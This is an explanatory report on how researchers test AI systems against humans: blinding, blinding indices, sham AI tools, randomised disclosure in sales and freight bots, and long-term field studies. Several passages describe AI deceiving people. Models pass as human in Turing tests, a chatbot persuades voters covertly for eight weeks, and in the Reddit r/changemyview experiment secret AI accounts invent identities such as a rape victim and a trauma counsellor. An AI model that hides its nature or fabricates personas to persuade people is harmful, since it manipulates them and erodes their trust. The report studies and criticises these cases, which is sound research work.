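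The study also gave both partners an advantage that scammers lack. Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and because they met both through a university project, they could reasonably assume that neither was a criminal. A stranger's text message comes with no such assurance, and most people may never answer it. The 46% therefore doesn't estimate how many people would fall for a scam. The experiment is better evidence that, once a conversation was under way, a model from 2025 could win people's trust at least as well as briefly trained humans could.

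People may adapt to this test too, becoming warier of friendly strangers as they hear more about AI scams, while newer models may be harder to recognise as AI. A laboratory that relied on an old result could be wrong in either direction, so it would need to repeat the test with newly recruited participants as well as with each new model.

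## Blinding participants and checking that it worked

A laboratory that tests whether its model could run scams needs participants who don't know that they face an AI. Researchers can arrange this through several forms of blinding, which means keeping participants or assessors from knowing whether an AI is involved. The form they use affects which questions they can answer with the trial.

| Form | What people are told | What a comparison can isolate |
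|---|---|---|
| AI presented as human | The partner is human | The partner effect, if others face real humans under the same label |
| Human presented as AI | The partner is an AI | The label effect with a human partner, if others know they face a human |
| Uncertain label | The partner may be either | The partner effect among people in doubt |
| Sham AI | An AI tool is helping | The value of the tool's advice, if others get the real tool |
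| Blinded assessors | Nothing about who did the work | The quality of the work, apart from the assessors' opinion of AI |

Presenting a human as an AI also lets researchers study a machine that they can't yet build or lawfully use. *Ghost Driver* did this by hiding a driver in a seat costume. A label that leaves open whether the partner is a human or an AI is true for every participant. But people may not treat that partner as they would one they firmly believe is human, although doubt did not make people less cooperative in Dvorak and colleagues' games. Participants may also spend the encounter trying to work out what they are facing.

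Blinding assessors is usually easiest, because they see only finished work. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, asked ten clinicians to review 80 past visits each. For every visit, the reviewer saw a list of diagnoses and orders (such as blood tests) and marked what was wrong or missing. Reviewers didn't know whether the list came from one of two AI models or showed what the patient's own clinician had done. They objected to the models' diagnoses about as often as to the clinicians', within a margin of one objection per visit, but the researchers could not show the same for orders. The patients' clinicians had made their decisions in 2022 and 2023, before anyone compared them with a model, so they had no reason to react to the AI.

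### What gives an AI away

Participants can recognize an AI when it answers a difficult question in two seconds or writes three tidy paragraphs where a person would write one line. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told AI models from humans with 72% accuracy, and the models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed both clues. Their participants typed questions in Finnish to a hidden person and to ChatGPT 5.2, then judged which was which. The researchers told the model to roughly match the person's word count, and showed both answers at the same time.

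Voices are harder to disguise. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that nine speech systems followed conversations almost as well as people but spoke with a mechanical rhythm and rarely hesitated or said "um". Some also volunteered that they were AI assistants. The researchers evened out the pauses and the volume, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed itself. They left out many human conversations with interruptions, because the systems could not yet interrupt people naturally. These steps made the two kinds of recording more alike than they would be in ordinary use.

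He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) had to disguise measurements instead of conversation in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, a trial of heart ultrasound. An AI or a sonographer, the specialist who performs ultrasound scans, first estimated what fraction of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A cardiologist then checked the estimate and could change it. To disguise the AI's work, the cardiologist was shown its tracing of only one heartbeat, though it could have traced the chamber in every frame. The cardiologists worked at a different time from the sonographers, so they couldn't notice that a human estimate took about two minutes and the AI's took none.

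Disguising the AI can change what the trial measures. Guidelines recommend averaging over several heartbeats, but people rarely have time to do so, so He and colleagues gave up this likely advantage of the AI to keep it disguised. A negotiating program that waits 30 seconds before each reply also differs somewhat from the program a company would use. Researchers can reduce the need for disguise by restricting both sides equally, for example by letting partners exchange only numerical offers, but then the trial can't show how well the AI talks.

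### How often current models pass

The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, shows how well such disguises can work. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports a rate of 56% for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 and much lower rates when the models had no persona.

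In Segersven and Henttonen's May 2026 test, 17 final judgments were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had expected the model to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

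In tests of speech, which are older, machines passed as human less often. By September 2025, listeners to Li and colleagues' recordings had taken the nine systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The listeners heard clips of other people's conversations, most of them under a minute long, and did not talk to the AI themselves.

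Newer systems may do much better. The American company Tavus tested its video model Griffin-Lite in one-minute calls, and 26 of 54 people (48%) took it for a real person, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026). Its previous system scored 2.4%. Callers may still have been able to tell Griffin-Lite from a real person. If they recognised real people as human 90% of the time, for instance, a trial comparing the two would be badly blinded.

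The ideal pass rate for blinding is 50%, so a high pass rate can also be a problem. Judges who pick GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time are telling the two apart quite reliably but mislabeling them. In a bargaining trial, participants would then suspect the real humans of being AI more often than they suspect the AI. The humans might get the worse offers that people usually make to a machine, which would make the AI look like the better negotiator.

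Turing tests are only a rough guide to whether a trial will stay blinded. Judges in a Turing test are looking for an AI, whereas someone negotiating a price may never consider that they could be facing one. But a trial may last for days instead of minutes, which gives participants more chances to notice the AI. Some participants are also better than others at recognizing AI. In Li and colleagues' test, the listeners who knew most about AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew least. Researchers therefore need to check whether the blinding worked on the trial's own participants.

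### Bang's blinding index

The usual check is to ask everyone what they think they faced, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. In 2004 the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a number that summarises the guesses in one arm of a trial, meaning one of the groups it compares:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses, including "don't know"

An index of 0 means that people guessed no better than chance, 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means that everyone named the wrong arm, so something misled them all. Segersven and Henttonen's measure has the same form and gives (17 − 16) ÷ 36 = 0.03.

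Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, used the index in a larger trial. Three senior radiologists reviewed ultrasound scans of newborns' brains. Either an AI or a junior radiologist had selected the images and made a first diagnosis. Before making their own diagnosis, the senior radiologists said which of the two they thought it was. They were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times:

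pooled index = (407 − 378) ÷ 1,519 = 0.019

The paper reports a blinding index of 0.007 for the AI's arm and −0.031 for the junior radiologists' arm. Under the usual definition, these values do not fit the paper's own counts, which show 29 more correct guesses than wrong ones across both arms. The AI's arm had 757 reviews, so 0.007 means about five more correct guesses than wrong ones. The other arm had 762, so −0.031 would mean about 24 more wrong guesses than correct ones, or 19 more wrong guesses overall. The numbers agree only if the second index is +0.031, since 5 + 24 = 29. Lin and colleagues seem to have counted the answer "AI" as positive in both arms, although it is the wrong answer in the junior radiologists' arm. The blinding was good either way, but in a trial with larger values the wrong sign could make correct guesses look like mistaken ones.

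Calculating the index separately for each arm is useful because a pooled figure can hide a strong belief. If every participant in a trial said "AI", the index would be +1 in the AI arm and −1 in the human arm, and two arms of equal size would average to zero. The arms would still be comparable, because participants in both held the same belief. But the trial would show how people treat a partner they believe is an AI, which wouldn't help researchers who wanted participants to believe they faced a human.

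He and colleagues' heart trial shows what a slightly worse result looks like.

| Cardiologist's guess | AI made the estimate | Sonographer made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 418 |
| Sonographer | 427 | 573 |
| Unsure | 756 | 764 |
| Blinding index | 0.075 | 0.088 |

(The paper's text attaches these two indices to the opposite arms, but its counts give the values shown here.)

Both papers treat any score between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but the cardiologists in He and colleagues' study still had a slight ability to tell the AI from the sonographers. Of their 1,975 definite guesses, 57% were correct, which is too many to put down to chance. The paper's discussion acknowledges this, although its abstract concludes that the cardiologists could not distinguish the two.

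Whether this matters depends on how strongly belief affects the outcome. A rough estimate of the bias is

bias = difference between the arms in the share who believe "AI" × effect of that belief

Cardiologists guessed "AI" for 32% of the AI's estimates and 24% of the sonographers', a difference of eight percentage points. If believing that an estimate came from an AI made them 20 points less likely to change it, the imperfect blinding would add about 1.6 points to the AI's advantage. The actual advantage was about ten points, so the imperfect blinding probably explains little of it. This calculation assumes the guesses fully reflect what the cardiologists believed, but some who answered "unsure" may have had a strong suspicion.

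In a small trial, an index near zero is weak evidence that blinding worked. Segersven and Henttonen's index of 0.03, based on 36 judges, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the true value could lie well outside the range that the medical papers call good.

### James's index

James's blinding index is an older measure that combines both arms. It runs in the other direction, from 0 when everyone guesses correctly to 1 when everyone answers "don't know". Random guessing gives 0.5. When the arms are about equal in size and people name each about equally often, it comes to roughly

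James's index = (1 + share answering "don't know" − pooled Bang index) ÷ 2

For the heart trial, this gives (1 + 0.435 − 0.082) ÷ 2 = 0.68. For the newborn trial, it gives (1 + 0.483 − 0.019) ÷ 2 = 0.73. Both results are above the 0.5 of random guessing only because so many people answered "don't know". James's index treats that answer as strong evidence of blinding, but a busy doctor may give it simply to avoid thinking about the question. Each "don't know" also pulls Bang's index towards zero. Without those answers, the heart trial's pooled Bang index rises from 0.08 to 0.14. If a report gives the raw counts, readers can calculate whichever version they trust.

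### When a correct guess reflects success

Participants can guess correctly because the AI did well, even if nothing else revealed the source. In Lin and colleagues' trial, senior radiologists changed 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior radiologists'. Suppose they had afterwards guessed the source of each diagnosis, choosing "junior radiologist" whenever they had changed it and guessing at random otherwise. The index would then have been about −0.06 in the AI's arm and 0.21 in the junior radiologists' arm. The second figure is outside the accepted range, even though the quality of the diagnoses would have been the only clue to their source.

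Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for the guess before the second diagnosis, but the radiologists had already seen the material and might have noticed a mistake. He and colleagues asked after each reading, and their data suggest that the guess was related to the size of the correction. Cardiologists changed the AI's estimates by an average of 1.9 percentage points when they were unsure of the source, compared with 3.6 when they correctly guessed "AI". Perhaps an estimate that needed no correction gave them no clue to its source.

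This also makes it risky to analyse only the people who guessed wrongly or were unsure. The AI's advantage over sonographers was 1.7 points among unsure cardiologists and only 0.4 among those who guessed correctly. The cardiologists guessed after making their corrections, so the corrections may have influenced the guesses. The difference therefore doesn't show that the AI's advantage nearly disappears once doctors recognise it.

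It helps to ask participants early whether they think they face an AI, and to ask for their reasons. Someone who writes that the replies came too fast has noticed a flaw in the disguise, while someone who writes that the advice was too good for a junior doctor has noticed the AI's skill. The second kind of guess can still affect behaviour, for example by leading the participant to trust the partner more, but preventing it would have required making the AI worse at its job.

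### What blinded medical trials have found

Few medical trials of AI have blinded the doctors. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found 39 randomised trials published up to July 2021. Thirteen were blinded in some way, but only four were double-blind, which usually means that neither patients nor doctors know who is in which group. Two of the 39 used a sham intervention.

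In He and colleagues' trial, cardiologists changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers' by more than five percentage points. Cardiologists may have been reluctant to move far from any number they saw first, so this result alone doesn't show that the AI was more accurate. The researchers therefore also compared the final figures with those that cardiologists had reported when the patients were originally scanned. The average difference was 6.3 points when the AI had made the first estimate and 7.2 when a sonographer had.

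In the newborn trial, AI reduced the senior radiologists' work without improving the final result. Their final diagnoses matched the reference standard 97.5% of the time when the AI had made the first diagnosis and 97.9% when a junior radiologist had.

Blinding the doctor was harder in a colonoscopy trial, because the doctor has to respond to the AI during the examination. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned each patient to an examination with either a real detection system or a sham. An observer watched the alerts on a second monitor, hidden from the doctor, and reported them. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with the sham.

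Doctors had the same reason to try harder with the sham as with the real system, so the belief that an AI was helping cannot by itself explain why they found more adenomas with the real one. However, a spoken report differs from a box on the doctor's own screen, so the trial may not show exactly how much the system would help in normal use.

Later trials, which mostly let doctors see whether the AI was on, found effects of a similar size. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) combines 48 trials with 38,986 patients. With the three systems that had the best evidence, doctors found adenomas in 15 to 26% more patients than without AI. Wang and colleagues' blinded trial found an increase of about 23%. If doctors' enthusiasm had produced most of the benefit in the later trials, the blinded trial would probably have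 found a clearly smaller increase, although the systems and hospitals also differed.

### A sham that gives only false alarms

A sham AI is a placebo control that looks like the tool under test but gives no useful help. The largest trial to use one is IDEAL, which tests software for finding brain aneurysms, weak bulges in arteries that can burst. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for the trial, which covers 6,450 patients at 25 Chinese hospitals.

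The workstation assigns each scan at random to the real AI or the sham. A junior radiologist first reads the scan alone and marks any aneurysms. The software then shows only suspicious spots that the radiologist did not mark, and the radiologist decides whether to accept them. Finally, a senior radiologist reviews the report. Because the software never shows aneurysms the radiologist has already marked, the radiologist can't recognize the sham by its failure to show an obvious one.

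A sham AI that never raised an alarm would be easy to recognise, so the researchers trained theirs to raise false ones. In an earlier set of scans, the real AI flagged 93% of patients with an aneurysm and the sham flagged 2%. The real AI wrongly flagged 21% of healthy patients, and the sham 20%.

The team first tested the sham on 28 radiologists and 300 past patients, as Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, report. Radiologists found 20.7 percentage points more of the aneurysm cases with the real AI than with the sham. The paper concludes that the sham did not compromise their performance, because the loss stayed within a five-point margin set for the test. But radiologists did slightly worse with the sham than alone, by 2.6 points, and the confidence interval (1.4 to 3.8 points) excludes zero. After seeing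 its suggestions, they abandoned 44 of 823 correct findings and gained only seven new ones. A hospital that wants to know how much the AI improves on unaided work therefore needs to subtract this loss:

real AI − no AI = (real AI − sham) + (sham − no AI) = 20.7 − 2.6 = 18.1 points

The sham could also make the real AI look less useful than it is. The protocol expects about 12% of patients to have an aneurysm. At that rate, about 38% of the patients flagged by the real AI would have one, but only 24% of all those flagged by the real AI or the sham. Radiologists who can't tell the systems apart may learn to ignore alarms that they would have taken seriously in a hospital with only the real AI. A third group with no AI would reveal the sham's effect on reading, but measuring this loss of trust would require some radiologists who only ever used the real AI.

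IDEAL will use Bang's index to check the blinding. A good suggestion can reveal the real AI, so a positive index may partly reflect how well the tool works. The trial had published no results by early December 2026, and CenterWatch's *IDEAL Study* gives 31 December as its estimated completion date.

### Why people can't become unaware again

Researchers often test each person under both conditions, because comparing people with themselves requires fewer participants. Half the participants take the conditions in one order and half in the other, so that practice or tiredness doesn't bias the result. In the aneurysm test, for example, each radiologist read the scans twice, with a break in between to let their memory of the scans fade, but a break won't make people forget that a study includes a hidden AI.

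This problem arose in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026). Its 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. They knew it was a chatbot. At first they did not know that the headset measured their heart rate and pupil size, or that the chatbot used these measurements to adapt its arguments in one of the first two conversations. Before the third conversation, the experimenter told them that the chatbot would now read these signals, but it received them in only one of the last two conversations.

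In the first half, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. This comparison is sound because the order of the two conversations varied between people. In the second half, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points and ratings were lower overall. Learning about the sensors may have made people resist. They may also have grown tired of a chatbot that contradicted them. Everyone learned about the sensors at the same point, so the data can't separate these two explanations, and Wei and colleagues draw no causal conclusion about disclosure.

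One solution is to leave a random half of the participants uninformed until the end:

effect of telling people = (second half − first half, people told) − (second half − first half, people not told)

If ratings fell by 1.0 point among people who were told and by 0.6 among those who weren't, telling them would account for 0.4 points of the fall. This design needs a larger study, because it estimates the effect of telling people by comparing two groups.

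Experiments on labels have a little more freedom because each label concerns a different partner. A participant can meet one partner labelled as an AI and another labelled as a human, in either order. But anyone who has met an AI in the first round knows that the study uses AIs, and may doubt the human label in the second. If participants must be completely unsuspecting, researchers can use only each person's first encounter.

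### Consent and deception

Informed consent normally means telling people what will happen to them and letting them refuse. This is impossible when a trial presents an AI as human or a human as an AI, because a form that asked people to agree to being told something false about their partner would reveal the deception.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants if the study's likely value justifies it and there is no workable alternative. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can (debriefing) and let participants withdraw their data. An ethics committee usually has to approve the plan beforehand. Wei and colleagues' committee approved a study that covered everyday topics, let participants leave at any time and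 ended with a debriefing.

Debriefing can't undo every effect of deceiving participants. Someone who has confided in a sympathetic partner for a week may be hurt to learn that the partner was a program. When a human is presented as an AI, participants may disclose things they would never tell a stranger, then learn that a stranger read them. Debriefed participants may also suspect a hidden AI in the next study they join, or warn their friends, which can make later deceptions harder to maintain.

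A partial solution is to ask participants to agree that the researchers may withhold or misstate something about the study, without telling them what. American federal rules exempt some brief, harmless experiments on adults from the usual requirements, but an experiment involving deception qualifies only if participants have agreed in advance to be deceived. This general consent doesn't show that they would accept a particular deception. A person might accept being misled about the purpose of a memory test but not about whether a confidant is human. Researchers can learn more by describing the full design to a separate group of similar people and asking whether they would have minded being deceived in this way.

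Researchers can avoid lying to participants by using an uncertain label. Participants agree to deal with a partner who may be a human or an AI, just as patients in a drug trial agree to take a pill that may be a placebo. The cardiologists in the heart trial gave informed consent, yet could rarely be sure whether a human or an AI had made an estimate. This may be enough blinding for a trial that compares an AI's skill with a human's, because participants are equally suspicious of both partners.

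In a conversation, a model can still tell the lie that the label was meant to avoid, either by answering "no" when a participant asks whether it is an AI or by mentioning its children. The researchers can announce that neither partner will answer questions about identity, and apply the rule to the humans too.

An uncertain label doesn't suit a scam trial, because it would give participants a warning that real victims don't get. Researchers may have to hide the AI altogether, but their volunteers have at least agreed to be in a study, unlike people in a covert field study.

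## Studying AI in real use

Naturalistic deployment means studying a system in real use, with people who have their own reasons to deal with it. For example, a freight company might compare several versions of the call its voice bot makes to truck drivers about loads. The drivers never volunteered, so the result doesn't depend on what sort of person volunteers. They have real pay at stake, and because they don't know about the comparison, they can't act differently to please a researcher.

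The driver can still react to the AI, for example by hanging up. To measure how large that reaction is, a company has to vary what it tells people.

### Disclosing the AI at random

A company that already uses an AI to make calls can test the effect of disclosure by changing one sentence of the script. Before each call, it decides at random whether the bot will disclose that it is an AI. The bot otherwise follows the same script, and the company compares the results of the two groups, including people who hung up.

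*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. In the plainest version of the call, the bot introduced itself as a dispatcher and asked whether the driver could take a load. In another, it first said it was an AI. Three more versions added interjections such as "well" and "super", filler words such as "so, um", or both. The last version used interjections, filler words and the disclosure.

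The paper's abstract says that disclosure reduced response rates by about 11%. The online appendix shows that this means percentage points, with the rate falling from about 85% to 74%, a relative drop of 13%. Drivers had to pick up before they could hear the disclosure, so a response presumably means talking to the bot. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the main regressions in Xu and colleagues' appendix.

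| Version of the call | Responded | Showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 85% | 35% |
| Plain speech, with disclosure | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections | 91% | 46% |
| Filler words | 92% | 55% |
| Interjections and filler words | 92% | 49% |
| Interjections and filler words, with disclosure | 87% | 50% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that humanlike speech may counteract the harm from disclosure. A disclosed bot with humanlike speech got about as many responses as an undisclosed bot with plain speech, and disclosure lowered its response rate by only 5.5 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for the plain bot. But humanlike speech doesn't seem to have made drivers mind the disclosure less. Disclosure raised the share of drivers who didn't respond from 15% to 26% with plain speech and from about 8% to 13% with humanlike speech, both increases of a little over 70%. The second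 increase was smaller in percentage points because humanlike speech had already halved the share of drivers who didn't respond.

Although disclosure led fewer drivers to respond, the platform may not have lost any freight as a result. Among all the drivers called, disclosure changed the share who showed interest by less than one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about two points lower to four points higher. Most of the drivers it put off would apparently have turned the load down anyway.

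The experiment is older than its publication date suggests. The working paper *Chatbots in Logistics* described it in December 2022, when few drivers could have had much experience with chatbots like ChatGPT.

An even older field experiment found a much larger effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from bots or human workers. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, purchase rates fell by almost 80%. This drop is relative, unlike the 11 points in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Customers also ended calls early. Luo and colleagues concluded from further analysis that they did so because they thought the disclosed bot knew less and cared less.

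The two experiments measured different things, but their results still differ on the outcomes closest to a sale. Disclosure reduced sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment but did not noticeably reduce drivers' interest in a load. This may be because a driver looking for work can benefit from an offer whoever makes it, whereas a customer has to trust the caller about a financial product. Luo and colleagues' result is useful as history but a poor guide to how customers would react now, because bots were less capable and less familiar then.

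Companies can't repeat these experiments everywhere, because European rules now require most live services to tell every user that they are dealing with an AI. A company could still vary the wording or prominence of the notice.

### People who leave once they know

If some people hang up when a bot discloses that it is an AI, those who stay on the line are not comparable with those who stay when it doesn't disclose this. In a hypothetical trial, a company calls 1,000 people with each version of a sales call.

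| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| People called | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stayed on the line | 800 | 500 |
| Bought | 200 | 150 |
| Buyers as a share of those who stayed | 25% | 30% |
| Buyers as a share of everyone called | 20% | 15% |

Disclosure led to 50 fewer sales, but a company that looked only at completed calls would conclude that it helps sales. Disclosure drove away many people who were unlikely to buy, so the remaining customers looked keener.

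Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the truck drivers. Among all the drivers called, interest in the load was almost the same whether or not the bot disclosed that it was an AI. Among those who responded, interest was 7.5 points higher with disclosure, which on its own could suggest that honesty had won drivers over.

Counting everyone solves the problem for sales, because a person who hangs up has bought nothing, but not for satisfaction, because people who hang up usually give no rating. For satisfaction, researchers can calculate a range for the effect on people who would stay either way. In the invented example, if disclosure never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left, about 500 of the 800 people who stayed without disclosure would also have stayed with it, but nobody knows which 500. Their average rating must lie between the average of the 500 lowest ratings and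 the average of the 500 highest. Comparing both with the average rating of the 500 who stayed after disclosure gives the smallest and largest possible effects. If many people leave, the range may be too wide to be useful.

### Choosing at random who serves the customer

A company deciding whether to replace some of its staff with AI needs a different experiment. The company assigns each customer to a human or an AI before any contact, keeps returning customers in the same group, and compares the groups over the same hours. If it tells customers about the AI, the difference between the groups is the sum of the partner and label effects, which is the figure the company needs.

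*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports such a trial of Javo, a sales bot made by Tannenbaum's employer. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly offered visitors to 20 shopping, travel and service websites a chat with human staff or with Javo, which introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant". Others got a competing bot or no assistant. Among visitors who sent at least one message, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo made a purchase, booking or serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff.

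This suggests that disclosure need not ruin a modern bot's sales, but the comparison has the weakness described above, because it leaves out visitors who saw the words "AI shopping assistant" and never wrote anything. The bot's window also greeted people after 25 seconds on product pages, while the human group saw each website's usual chat window, so the two may have attracted different customers. Tannenbaum avoided this problem when comparing Javo with no assistant on a larger set of websites, by counting revenue from every visitor, whether or not they used the chat. Revenue was 10% higher with Javo. Comparing Javo with human staff in the same way would be more informative than comparing purchase rates among people who chatted.

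Companies can also randomise staff instead of customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. In August 2024, one group of workers began supervising an AI that handled suitable chats, while the others continued to answer every chat themselves. The evidence is weaker than 680,676 independent chats would provide, because each worker handled many of them. The treatment period lasted only 17 days. Alibaba then gave the AI to all its workers, so there was no longer a comparison group for studying how customers or staff adapted.

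### Following people for months

People may try a new AI out of curiosity and then lose interest, or distrust it at first and get used to it. Measuring these changes takes months. Comparing the first month with the sixth isn't enough, because the season may have changed, the developer may have updated the software, and people who disliked the AI may have stopped using it.

A better design is to give people access to the AI on randomly chosen dates. The researchers record every update to the AI and follow everyone who received access, including those who stop using it. After six months, they compare people who have had the AI throughout with people who have just received it. Both groups use the same software in the same season, so a difference between them probably comes from experience with the AI.

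YunYou Freight adopted humanlike speech for its bot after the experiment, and Xu and colleagues compared calls before and after the change for 572 drivers. Response rates rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4 points. The improvement fits the experiment's results, but there was no comparison group, so a change in the freight market could have caused some of it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed 3,160 American voters for about three months. The researchers recruited and paid the participants, so the study was only partly naturalistic, but people used the chatbot for their own purposes as well as for set tasks. During the first four weeks, while participants got used to the chatbot, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. A one-day trial of an unfamiliar chatbot would miss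 this change.

For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the views of a randomly chosen group of participants. The participants knew they were using an AI but not that it had instructions to persuade them. At the end, some of the other participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

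Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60%. If hidden persuasion affected only that 60%, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So a passing remark also seems to persuade people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

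The timing of the measurements explains little of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably. The effect of that discussion fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded by the same proportion, about 0.22 would remain, still more than six times the effect of hidden persuasion.

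Trials that tell people what to discuss, like most of the persuasion experiments described earlier, therefore measure the effect of a conversation once it happens. To predict a chatbot's effect in real use, researchers also need to know how often such conversations happen. However, the small effect that Velez and colleagues found may not apply when a campaign or a scammer uses an AI that contacts people and chooses the subject.

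### Rare harms and unpublished results

Researchers need many conversations to study rare harms, and real use can produce far more than a laboratory can. Suppose that one in 10,000 customers of a human advice service comes to serious harm, and that replacing the staff with an AI doubles the rate. An experiment would need about 235,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial of 10,000 customers could find no serious harm even if the true rate were three in 10,000, so a smaller trial may give false reassurance.

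Usually only companies have that many customers, and they choose what to publish. A company has good reason to announce that its disclosed bot sells as much as its staff, but may prefer to keep quiet if customers hung up. The published experiments may therefore understate how much disclosure puts customers off. Tannenbaum's trial is also hard for outsiders to check, because only 21 of the 100 websites in the wider study agreed to be named in the paper. Companies could reduce the problem of selective publication by publicly registering each trial and its main outcome before it starts, so that readers could see which results never appeared.

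The Coalition for Independent Technology Research wrote *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) in response to an academic experiment on Reddit. The Coalition asks regulators and technology companies to support transparency about experiments on the public. It thinks companies are probably running many unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists have.

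### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling the people involved about the AI or the study. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

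*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary the researchers wrote during the experiment, describes three randomly assigned versions. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their past comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and a model picked the best one. A researcher checked that the reply wasn't harmful, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

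The AI earned deltas for 17% of its comments when it saw only the post, 18% when it also had personal details and 9% when it imitated successful comments. Humans earned deltas for 3% of their comments. The difference between 17% and 18% gives little reason to think that the personal details helped.

The comparison with humans is less secure, because the researchers did not assign posts at random to humans and the AI. The AI skipped posts that required recent knowledge, and it had 16 attempts at each reply. The researchers also left out posts that their authors later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and the three groups were about equal in size, the AI's overall rate would have been about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. This assumption is harsh on the AI if the human rate also leaves out deleted posts.

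The AI could also invent a personal history to support its arguments. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The experiment had no group of posters who received comments labelled as AI, and none who received comments without invented identities, so it can't show how much of the AI's success depended on hiding that it was an AI or on inventing identities.

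The researchers reported that no user had suspected an AI. But *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers told users that 21 of their original 34 accounts had been shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid those accounts' posts from everyone else.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it afterwards. The moderators told members in April 2025 and said they would have refused permission. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and one moderator told Ho that it had been "a safe human place". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Retraction Watch reports that Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.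 Losing that trust could harm even members who never read an AI comment.

In a prompt to the model that inferred users' personal details, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers argued that people who know about a study can't show how they would react to a malicious actor's hidden AI. They said they had checked every comment and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They wrote in their summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and given them non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

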